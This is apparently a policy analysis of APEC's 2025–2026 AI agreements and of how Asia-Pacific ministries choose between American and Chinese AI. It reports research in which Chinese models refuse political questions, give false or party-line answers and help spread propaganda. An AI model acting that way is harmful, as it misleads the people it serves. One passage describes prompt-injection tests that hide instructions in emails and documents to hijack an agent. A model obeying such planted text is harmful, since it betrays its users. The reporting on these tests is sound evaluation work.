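A separate organization would give China some things that APEC cannot. It could have its own staff, take members from Africa and the Middle East, and work from founding rules that China helped to write. The United States could not block it just by withholding consent, as it can in APEC. Washington is unlikely to welcome it, since the State Department harshly criticized Beijing's vision of AI governance in February.

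APEC's members have not taken up China's proposed organization. The leaders left it out of the AI Initiative they adopted in Gyeongju, which refers only to complementing the work of "appropriate specialized international organizations". China chaired the meetings in 2026, but the organization does not appear in the ministers' or leaders' AI texts, or even in the Foreign Ministry's list of 75 results. China may have expected a refusal, or it may have preferred to recruit members elsewhere. Its silence in APEC is therefore weak evidence of how much support the proposal has in the rest of the world.

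### Gyeongju: the AI Initiative

APEC's main agreement on AI is still the AI Initiative (2026–2030), which its leaders agreed to during South Korea's year as host. Its goals are to help economies transition to AI, to build skills, and to attract investment in data centers, networks and power.

APEC's members committed themselves to very little. Reviews of an economy's readiness for AI are voluntary. If a health ministry's review found that half its hospitals still kept X-rays on film, nobody in APEC could make it publish the result or buy scanners. The firmest commitment is for APEC's own officials, whose groups on the digital economy and telecommunications will check progress together every year and hold a final review in 2030.

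The United States could be happy with most of the text, because the leaders wrote about innovation and private investment and proposed no new regulation. China could welcome the sections on capacity building, closing gaps between economies, and AI "for the benefit of all". Other members share these positions, and Peru or Viet Nam has at least as much reason as China to want training.

The leaders acknowledged "member economies' different approaches to their respective AI policies", wording that suits both the United States and China. American officials can cite it against pressure to regulate more, and Chinese officials can cite it against criticism of censorship. Thailand or Chile can also cite it if either wants rules that neither power likes.

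The leaders were more cautious about the word "safety". In August 2025, the digital and AI ministers had mentioned risks to "safety, trust, reliability and accessibility" in a statement (APEC, 2025). By November, the leaders' AI Initiative had a similar list, but with "security" in place of "safety". In English, "security" suggests protection from hackers, while "safety" suggests preventing an AI system from harming people by mistake. The Chinese word *anquan* covers both, so Chinese negotiators may have given up less than the English wording implies.

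### From Guangzhou to Chengdu

APEC members discussed AI at the Guangzhou meetings of February 2026, but the meetings produced no agreement by ministers or leaders. China used them to set out its goals for the year, and its foreign minister, Wang Yi, asked members to work toward a "clear, substantive outcome document" for the leaders, according to Xinhua's *Chinese FM outlines key tasks of APEC China 2026* (2026).

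Wang also called for the "safe and orderly flow of people, goods, capital and data", according to Shenzhen Government Online. Data flows matter for AI because a hospital that rents an American cloud service may have to send its X-rays to a server abroad. The United States generally wants few limits on such transfers, which help its cloud companies. China requires official approval for some of them, and the word "orderly" is consistent with that requirement.

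More than 500 people from APEC economies came to Chengdu in July for two weeks of digital events. On 23 July the ministers adopted the Chengdu Statement (APEC, 2026). In its 18 paragraphs, the ministers "encourage" something more than 15 times, but they set no deadlines and create no new review.

The statement's wording reflects bargaining over how technology is shared. The ministers supported sharing AI knowledge and technologies, which developing economies have long wanted and China supports, but they said the sharing should be voluntary and "on mutually acceptable terms". An American chip company or a Chinese battery company can therefore refuse a request for its designs without going against the statement.

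The ministers made a similar compromise on open source, which means software or models that others may freely use and change. Support for open source helps Alibaba and other Chinese developers, whose open models are popular abroad. The ministers praised "trusted" open-source approaches and asked members to support projects with strong security, while respecting data protection and intellectual property. American officials often use "trusted" to mean "not Chinese", but the ministers did not define the word. The United States had promised to support open models in its own AI Action Plan, so it also had reasons to accept the paragraph on open source.

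Other parts could help either side's companies. The ministers want small firms to have "affordable and easy-to-deploy" products, which suits both sellers of cheap Chinese models and American companies that offer free versions. They also favor AI that fits local needs. For the health ministry, that would mean checking the X-ray software on its own patients first. Thailand's digital minister, Chaichanok Chidchob, had a different priority from both powers. Xinhua reported that he cared more about whether every economy could take part than about which one was moving faster.

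China held a separate AI forum in Chengdu the next day. In the forum's statement (APEC, 2026), members moved closer to American wording than the ministers had. They called cross-border data flows "critical to AI development" and praised "market-oriented and innovation-driven approaches". They also repeated the support for open source and welcomed capacity building, so China also got some of what it wanted. Members firmly promised only to discuss AI at the full meetings of APEC's digital economy group.

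### Shenzhen: the disappearance of "AI"

China wanted the leaders to go further in November. At Dalian in August, it proposed a set of outcomes for the summit, including one on AI, according to APEC's *Senior Officials Push for Practical Outcomes as Economic Pressures Mount* (2026). Shenzhen Government Online reported that Peru's senior official, Marco Balarezo, called China's proposals on AI and other subjects comprehensive.

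The leaders adopted a technology statement, on employment and prosperity, that uses "AI" only in the name of the Gyeongju initiative (APEC, 2026). They wrote about "digital and emerging technologies" instead. The passages on innovation in the Shenzhen declaration, issued in English as the "Shenzhen Outlook" (APEC, 2026), also use "AI" only in the initiative's name. A year earlier, the leaders had named artificial intelligence in the second paragraph of their declaration (APEC, 2025).

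In Chengdu, the ministers warned in English of the "deliberate misuse of AI and other emerging technologies". The leaders repeated the warning in their Shenzhen declaration, but the English version refers to "digital and emerging technologies" instead. The Chinese version, printed in APEC's *2026年亚太经合组织领导人深圳展望* (2026), still names artificial intelligence. The simplest explanation is that negotiators changed the English late and the translators worked from an older draft, but the translators may also have chosen a more specific term.

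If the change was deliberate, a likely reason is that the Trump administration has switched to the term "super intelligence" since the Chengdu meeting. The Quad had handled that switch with a footnote. "Digital and emerging technologies" allowed the 21 economies to avoid choosing a term, but it also made the text vaguer, since the phrase covers quantum computers and perhaps payment apps as well.

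The two versions also differ on data flows and digital transactions. In English, the leaders promised to continue cooperation on "facilitating the flow of data across borders" and on trust in digital transactions. The Chinese text covers cooperation on cross-border data flows and the security of transactions, but omits "facilitating". APEC works in English, so the Chinese version does not change what members agreed. But a Chinese official who reads only that version will see a promise to work together on data flows, which could include controlling them.

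On the whole, the United States did better in Shenzhen than China might have hoped. The leaders kept the phrase "market-oriented and innovation-driven approaches", recognized the importance of intellectual property, and dropped the ministers' July support for open source. China kept language on closing digital divides, training workers and giving small companies accessible tools, as well as its theme of an "Asia-Pacific community" in the title. Nobody has published the drafts, so it is impossible to tell which government asked for which change.

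The technology statement is mainly about jobs. The leaders promised training for workers whose jobs change and said they would protect workers' rights. They also supported the use of new technology in healthcare. APEC's human resources group will lead the work, and senior officials will report on it every year.

| Text | Follow-up | Wording that suits Washington | Wording that suits Beijing |
|---|---|---|---|
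| AI Initiative, Gyeongju, November 2025 | Yearly progress checks, final review in 2030 | Innovation, private investment, "different approaches" | Capacity building, benefits for all, "different approaches" |
| Guangzhou discussions, February 2026 | No ministers' or leaders' text on AI | None agreed | None agreed, though Wang called for "safe and orderly" data flows |
| Ministers' statement, Chengdu, 23 July 2026 | No new review | Data flows, voluntary sharing of technology | Open source, affordable products, technical assistance |
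| AI forum statement, Chengdu, 24 July 2026 | AI discussions in the digital economy group | Cross-border data flows, market-oriented policy | Open source, capacity building |
| Leaders' declaration, Shenzhen, November 2026 | Endorses the technology statement | Market-oriented policy, data flows, intellectual property | Closing digital divides, shared benefits |
| Technology statement, Shenzhen, November 2026 | Yearly report by senior officials | A market-oriented environment | Capacity building, full employment |

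### What the members could not agree to write

APEC's AI texts do not address whether a supplier's government can cut off the service, read the data or block the next shipment of chips, though a ministry choosing between an American and a Chinese supplier would want to know this. The members endorse "trusted" and "resilient" infrastructure without naming a test for either, and they never mention export controls on chips. They also say nothing about Chinese models that censor their answers, although the State Department treated this as a central problem in February.

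The agreements also contain little about the dangers of the most capable AI systems. The risks they list are data breaches, online scams and deliberate misuse. The ministers in Chengdu expressed "deep concern" about scams, which cost people in the region a great deal of money. The agreements omit accidents with powerful AI agents, even though Chen Xu, who chaired the senior officials, had described safe deployment as a focus two days before the Shenzhen declaration came out.

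China also failed to secure some of its priorities outside AI. Wang had urged members in Guangzhou to safeguard the World Trade Organization's central place in trade, but the leaders did not mention the organization in Shenzhen. The United States had gone to Guangzhou with complaints about China's fishing fleet. The leaders agreed to fight illegal fishing, including with methods based on science and technology, but named no country. Both American and Chinese makers of tracking systems can cite that commitment in their sales pitches.

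### Cooperation between the two governments

These texts reflect agreement as well as competition, since both governments had to accept every one of them. Some of their work in APEC also overlaps. China's Foreign Ministry lists an APEC initiative on digital trade policy dialogue and AI innovation among the trade results. Its title closely resembles that of the US Trade Representative's self-funded project. The ministry gives no details, but if the two are the same, China has counted an American project among the results of its year as host.

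The United States and China also both address energy. The US Department of Energy leads an APEC project on power for AI, while China's list includes the task force on AI and energy and a set of policy recommendations for 2026–2030. Data centers need reliable electricity whoever makes the chips, so engineers from both countries can discuss power supply without settling which country should sell AI technology to economies such as Indonesia.

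Harder subjects, such as chip controls or a warning system for accidents with AI agents, would fit better in direct talks between the United States and China than in APEC, because the two governments could make promises to each other that the forum's voluntary rules do not allow. Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026 gave them a chance to discuss AI without the 19 other APEC economies. Попов (2026), in *Си Цзиньпин*, noted that Russian state television had also reported plans for talks among Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin around the Shenzhen summit, but did not connect those talks to AI.

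Direct talks between Washington and Beijing put smaller economies at a disadvantage. A deal on chips could change what a Malaysian data center can buy, and Malaysia would have no say in it. In APEC, Malaysia can at least object to the wording of a joint statement.

### No APEC text supports the American fund

None of these agreements mentions the $20 million fund. The Gyeongju initiative comes closest to supporting it. In it, the leaders acknowledged South Korea's decision to create an Asia-Pacific AI Center, which South Korea pays for and runs itself. They also acknowledged "similar initiatives and efforts of other economies". If the United States had announced its fund by then, which is possible under Mace's dating, an American official could say that the phrase covers it.

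That would be a generous reading. The leaders named the Korean center because the host wanted it there, and they could have named an American fund in the same sentence if the United States had asked and China had agreed. Acknowledging a program also doesn't mean endorsing it, and the phrase would also cover China's new centers.

In Chengdu, the ministers encouraged AI adoption through training and "technical assistance", which the fund would probably pay for. An American diplomat can fairly argue that the fund serves a purpose all 21 members share. But no APEC text favors American AI over anyone else's, and a government that accepts American help can cite the same sentence from Chengdu to justify taking a course from China.

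## How partner economies choose between American and Chinese AI

Most people in APEC's developing economies do not use generative AI yet, so many ministries there can still choose a supplier before their staff get used to a particular product. About one in nine working-age people in Thailand used it in the second half of 2025, according to Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025*.

### Who uses which AI

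Microsoft estimates these shares for the Southeast Asian, Latin American and Pacific island members of APEC, apart from Brunei:

| Economy | Working-age people who used generative AI, second half of 2025 |
|---|---|
| Singapore | 60.9% |
| Viet Nam | 23.5% |
| Chile | 20.8% |
| Malaysia | 19.7% |
| Philippines | 18.3% |
| Mexico | 17.8% |
| Peru | 14.7% |
| Indonesia | 12.7% |
| Thailand | 10.7% |
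| Papua New Guinea | 7.3% |

By the first quarter of 2026, the share had reached 63.4 percent in Singapore and 26.5 percent in Viet Nam, according to Vietnam Investment Review's *Vietnam posts second-highest AI adoption in Southeast Asia* (2026).

Microsoft estimates these figures from anonymous data from its own products, adjusting for each economy's devices, internet access and population. Someone who asked a chatbot one question counts as much as a programmer who uses one all day. The method may also miss a lot of Chinese AI use. Microsoft puts AI use in China at 16 percent, while surveys by S&P Global (2026) put it at 89 percent of online adults. The surveys leave out people without internet access and include later data, but those differences can hardly explain such a large gap.

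According to the surveys, South Koreans mostly use ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, even though Korean products are available, while people in China are most likely to use Doubao and DeepSeek. At the end of 2025, DeepSeek had 89 percent of the market in China and about 43 percent in Russia, according to EMARKETER's *DeepSeek is reshaping AI adoption in the developing world*. There seems to be no comparable public breakdown for Indonesia, Peru or Papua New Guinea.

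Chinese developers do much better among people who build their own AI products. American models once made up 60 percent of downloads on Hugging Face, a large online hub for open models, but The Wire China, a business magazine, reports that their share had fallen steeply by November 2025. On OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many models, Chinese open models averaged 13 percent of traffic in 2025 and peaked at nearly 30 percent, according to ARY News' *Chinese open-source AI models capture nearly 30% of global usage*.

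| Measure | What it counts | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's estimate | People who used any generative AI product | Whose AI they used, how much, and probably some Chinese apps |
| S&P Global's surveys | What online adults say they use | People who are offline, and every APEC member except China and South Korea |
| Hugging Face downloads | Copies of open models | Closed models, and whether anyone used the copy |
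| OpenRouter traffic | Text that models process through one service | Developers' own services and models that run locally |

Chinese AI could be more common in government offices than the usage figures suggest, because a ministry that downloads a Chinese model once and runs it for three years adds one download to Hugging Face's count and nothing to OpenRouter's. But many downloaded models are never used, and not every Chinese model is popular. A month after its release, Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, had less than 5 percent as many downloads as OpenAI's open-weight model, gpt-oss, had at the same age, according to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing office.

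### Capability and language

American models are more capable overall, but the lead is short. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that this Chinese open-weight model, released in June 2026, roughly equaled OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released six months earlier. In July 2026, Moonshot introduced Kimi K3, which rivaled leading American systems on several benchmarks, according to Lim and Wen's *As US ups stakes on AI, can China win over the world* (2026).

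The gap between Chinese and American models varies by task. On graduate-level science questions, China's GLM-5.2 scored 91 percent and OpenAI's newer GPT-5.5 scored 96. On a test of rewriting software in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 42 and GPT-5.5 scored 78. A health ministry would not notice the difference if it used AI to answer patients' questions about clinic hours, but it probably would if it wanted an AI agent to rebuild its billing system. Neither test measures how well a product reads chest X-rays.

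Zenobia Chan, writing in The Straits Times, argues in *For South-east Asia, the AI race is about access, not supremacy* (2026) that the region needs AI that is locally relevant, continuously available and politically accessible more than it needs the smartest model. South Korea's experience supports the point about relevance. On a benchmark based on the Korean university entrance exam, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 scored 16, GPT-4o scored 75 and GPT-5 scored 100. Use of AI in the country then rose from 25.9 to 30.7 percent within half a year, the largest increase anywhere in Microsoft's data. Better Korean contributed to the rise, as did government promotion of AI and a fashion for turning photographs into cartoons, which brought in millions of new users.

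### What three governments chose

AI Singapore, a government-funded national program, has used models from both countries. It built earlier versions of its SEA-LION models on open-weight models from Google and Meta, then switched to Qwen for the flagship, probably in part because Alibaba had trained Qwen on more than a hundred languages. Because it used open weights and did the local training itself, the program could change base models between versions, which few health ministries could do.

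In 2025 Malaysia's government chose American AI for its own offices, giving about 445,000 public officers access to Gemini through Google's office software. Convenience probably mattered more than the quality of the model, since officials who already write documents in that software can start using Gemini the same day. To run a downloaded model, the government would first have needed servers and an interface.

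Australia ruled a supplier out. In February 2025 it banned DeepSeek's apps and services from government devices on security grounds.

Buying Chinese technology does not seem to commit a government to Chinese rules. Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines use Chinese digital technology but take their rules from elsewhere, according to an article in The Diplomat by Ilaria Carrozza, summarized in IANS's *Southeast Asian nations adopting China's digital tech* (2026). Indonesia's cyber agency, for example, bases its guidance on an international security standard. This weakens the American argument that whoever supplies the technology also sets the standards.

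### The price of a million questions a month

Suppose the health ministry wants a chatbot that answers a million questions a month from patients and clinic staff. It could pay an American company for each use, or run a Chinese open-weight model on rented machines inside the country. The comparison rests on these assumptions:

- Each question uses 1,500 tokens of input (the question, the instructions and a passage from a ministry document) and 300 tokens of output. A token is a piece of text, on average about three-quarters of an English word.
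- A small American model costs $1 per million input tokens and $5 per million output tokens, and a large one costs $5 and $25. Anthropic charged these prices for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 when it launched them in late 2025.
- An advanced chip costs $3 an hour to rent, for 730 hours a month.
- A small Chinese model needs one chip and a spare, and a large one needs eight chips.
- An engineer to run the machines costs $4,000 a month. The small model needs one and the large model two.

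The ministry would use 1.5 billion input tokens and 300 million output tokens a month.

| | American model, paid by use | Chinese open-weight model, hosted locally |
|---|---|---|
| Small model | $1,500 input + $1,500 output = **$3,000** | $4,380 chips + $4,000 staff = **$8,380** |
| Large model | $7,500 input + $7,500 output = **$15,000** | $17,520 chips + $8,000 staff = **$25,520** |

At this volume, the American models are cheaper, although the Chinese ones are free to download. The ministry pays for its rented chips even at night, when few people ask questions. Local hosting would become cheaper at about 2.8 million questions a month for the small model and 1.7 million for the large one, if the same machines could handle the load.

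The result depends heavily on how long the answers are. If the models reasoned at length before replying and used 3,000 output tokens per question, the small American model would cost $16,500 and the large one $82,500. The local machines would cost the same as before, as long as they could generate the extra tokens fast enough. Languages such as Thai may also need more tokens than English for the same sentence. The chip and staff costs are guesses and model prices change often, so a real ministry should redo the calculation with current quotes.

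The ministry could also host an American model, gpt-oss, locally on the same kind of machines, or pay a cloud company by use to run a Chinese model. The cloud option may well be the cheapest, but a model with a low price per token can cost more overall if it needs more tokens or more attempts. In September 2025 CAISI found that DeepSeek's models cost more than American ones, according to Digital Watch's *US AI models outperform Chinese rival DeepSeek*.

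### Chips, data and security

Running a Chinese model locally may still require American chips. When CAISI tested GLM-5.2, it downloaded the model and ran it on Nvidia's H200, B200 and B300 chips. A Thai ministry that did the same would be subject to the US license rule of November 2026, unless it rented the chips from an exempt American company's data center in Thailand. If it rented them, the US government would still have some control over the service, even though the model was Chinese.

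Local hosting is attractive because patients' records can stay in the building, whichever country the model comes from. An American company's data center in the patients' country would satisfy some privacy laws, but the company would still have to obey American law.

An AI agent that the ministry hosts locally can still be attacked. If it reads email, for example, it may follow instructions that an attacker has hidden in a message. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 against such attacks in a simulated office, hiding instructions in emails, calendar entries and documents. None of the 31 publicly available attacks worked. GLM-5.2 withstood automated attacks tailored to each model for longer than other open-weight models did, but not for as long as closed American models. DeepSeek's models had been far easier to hijack in the 2025 tests.

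CAISI belongs to the department that promotes American AI exports, so a foreign government might reasonably want a second opinion on its evaluations. Its favorable findings about GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, are more convincing because they run against the department's interest.

### Do Chinese models spread propaganda and censorship?

In Guangzhou, the State Department accused Chinese AI of promoting party propaganda and censorship. The evidence for censorship is strong. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) tested four Chinese models and five American ones on 145 questions about Chinese politics, asking each question 100 times. When asked in Chinese, the Chinese models refused to answer between 10 and 60 percent of the time, with DeepSeek at about 36 percent. The American models refused less than 3 percent of the time. DeepSeek's answers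 were also completely wrong about 22 percent of the time, compared with 6 to 10 percent for the American models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize winner, as a Japanese scientist who worked on nuclear weapons.

Most of the models in that study date from 2023, and Chinese models might just be more cautious in general. In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested the second possibility by giving ten models the same political request and changing only the place. General caution would not produce the pattern they found. Chinese models refused much more often when the request concerned China than when it concerned a foreign or fictional country. They were also more likely to refuse help with organizing people than with expressing an opinion, even when the people supported the government.

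The results on propaganda are more mixed. CAISI measured how often models agreed with Chinese Communist Party talking points. Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26 percent of them in Chinese and 7 percent in English, but very few in Spanish or Arabic. Propaganda would therefore be less of a concern for a ministry in Peru than for a Chinese-language school in Malaysia. CAISI did not report results in Thai, Indonesian, Vietnamese or Filipino, the languages that would matter most for the fund's likely recipients in Southeast Asia.

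*InfoOps Bench* (Quelle, Bright and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 17 models would help spread propaganda by asking them to write social media posts based on harmful claims from Russian, Chinese and Iranian state-backed sources. DeepSeek V4 Pro passed the claim on intact or made it worse in 62 percent of cases, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 45 percent. A model from the French company Mistral had the highest rate, 91 percent, and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest, 9 percent. The rate seems to depend at least as much on the developer as on the country.

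The Chinese models stood out in a further test, which used accurate claims critical of China. All except GLM-5.2 were 55 to 78 percentage points less likely to write a post for these claims than for similar harmless ones.

Hosting a model locally removes any filter that the developer runs on its own servers, but not what the model learned in training. Liu and colleagues found the extra refusals about China in open-weight models too. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (Frank, 2026) examined small models directly from their weights and found that many no longer refused sensitive questions but instead gave the Chinese Communist Party's version, especially in Chinese. A ministry that checks only for refusals would miss these answers.

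Altering a Chinese model can reduce its censorship. *Refusal Steering* (2025) describes a way to reduce refusals on Chinese political topics without retraining, and the altered models often gave balanced answers. Frank also got accurate answers from most of the models he altered, but one began to invent historical events. A new model built from a Chinese one may still be censored. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that models trained on the answers of DeepSeek's R1 picked up its censorship. Anyone who adapts a Chinese model for a school or a public chatbot should therefore test the finished product in the language its users speak.

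China rejects the accusation and presents its AI as a public good. But its rules require generative AI to uphold "core socialist values", as Pan and Xu note, and its regulators check how models answer political questions. A better defense of Chinese models is that most government work doesn't involve such questions. Pan and Xu found much smaller differences between Chinese and American models on less sensitive topics, and nobody has shown that censorship makes a model worse at scheduling appointments. Censorship is a greater risk for a Philippine ministry that uses AI to summarize news about the South China Sea.

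The US government has become less open about this evidence. In its AI Action Plan, the White House told CAISI to study censorship in Chinese models and publish the results as appropriate, but CAISI's July 2026 assessment of GLM-5.2 has no section on censorship. In a letter to the secretary of commerce, Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, asked why CAISI had reportedly stopped publishing such results. Foreign governments therefore have no official American result on censorship in GLM-5.2, the Chinese model that did best in Quelle and colleagues' test.

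### Which supply is more reliable

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which came back on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). A ministry whose chatbot depended on one of them would have needed a substitute for nearly three weeks, though a chatbot on an older model would presumably have kept working. The episode supports the fear behind many countries' talk of AI sovereignty, that a decision in Washington can interrupt a service abroad with little warning.

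China has started to build similar powers. On 16 October 2026 it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, as AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft would cover deploying restricted models overseas, but not accessing them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. It would exempt technology already public through open-source releases or papers, and simplify licensing for new open-source exports. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

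The exemption matters less to a ministry that has already downloaded a Chinese model, because nobody can take the file back. The ministry's problem would be getting a better version later. Even without export controls, the supply of new open models is uncertain. The Wire China reports that Alibaba's latest Qwen models are closed and available only by subscription, which worries Foong Chee Mun, the head of YTL AI Labs in Malaysia. MiniMax, another Chinese developer, now wants a share of the income from especially profitable uses of its newest open model. Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek have continued to release open models, though.

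An American service may stop suddenly, while a downloaded Chinese model is more likely to gradually become outdated. A ministry can reduce both risks by keeping a second model tested and ready.

Diplomatic pressure could make it harder to keep both options open. In August 2026, the State Department was preparing a letter telling partners that they could not join both American and Chinese AI initiatives, according to Reuters' *US to Tell Partners They Must Pick Sides in AI Race* (2026). Stanciuc's *The US is about to make its allies pick a side* (2026) reported that the draft was meant for 35 countries. Qi and Yin's *US AI take-sides push risks tech split, seen as futile gamble* (2026), published in the state-run Global Times, cited observers who called the demand coercive and bound to fail.

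The threat was to exclude countries that signed up to China's framework from the US-led coalition, not to forbid a hospital to run the Chinese model Qwen. Many governments are still trying to benefit from both sides, but experts quoted in AsiaOne's *As the US and China form AI blocs, countries are increasingly torn* (2026) think they may not be able to choose freely for much longer.

### What a small grant could change

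The $20 million fund could give each economy enough to pay for things that a ministry controls itself, such as trained staff, test questions in the local language, a hospital trial, or an adviser to compare suppliers' offers. A grant of that size would not make American models more capable, loosen chip licensing or stop Washington from interrupting a service.

The best argument for such a grant is that these are often the real obstacles. In the example above, the small American model would cost $36,000 a year, a minor expense next to an adviser's salary. If the ministry never gets as far as writing a tender, a better or cheaper model will not help. An adviser who arrives early can also influence a choice that lasts for years. Lee, in a brief for the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, argues that developing countries in Southeast Asia want immediate benefits from AI and find Chinese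 offers hard to resist, even when American technology is better. Warnings about dependence on China will not be enough to win them over, in his view. A grant could turn the warning into a useful product. (Google, which sells AI in the region, sponsored the brief.)

One argument against the fund is that some people in partner economies already use American AI without a grant. South Koreans chose ChatGPT and Gemini over Korean products, and Malaysia's government already had Google's office software. In places like these, the fund would mostly pay for choices people would have made anyway. Where Chinese models are ahead, it is because developers can download and modify them for free, which a training course does not change. American money also does not guarantee American technology, since the learning platform that Google's charitable arm supports may be using a model built on a Chinese one.

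No known study compares ministries that received this kind of grant with similar ones that did not, so neither argument has been tested directly. A small grant seems more likely, on the available evidence, to change whether and how well a ministry uses AI than whose AI it uses. The exception would be a ministry with few technical staff and no strong preference that is about to buy its first large system, because a few months of advice might decide which supplier it chooses.

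The grant could best help a ministry choosing an AI product by paying for a fair trial of several products on X-rays from its own patients or questions from its own citizens. A fair trial would have to include Chinese models, and the US government may be unwilling to pay for one from a fund for the adoption of American AI, since a Chinese model might win.
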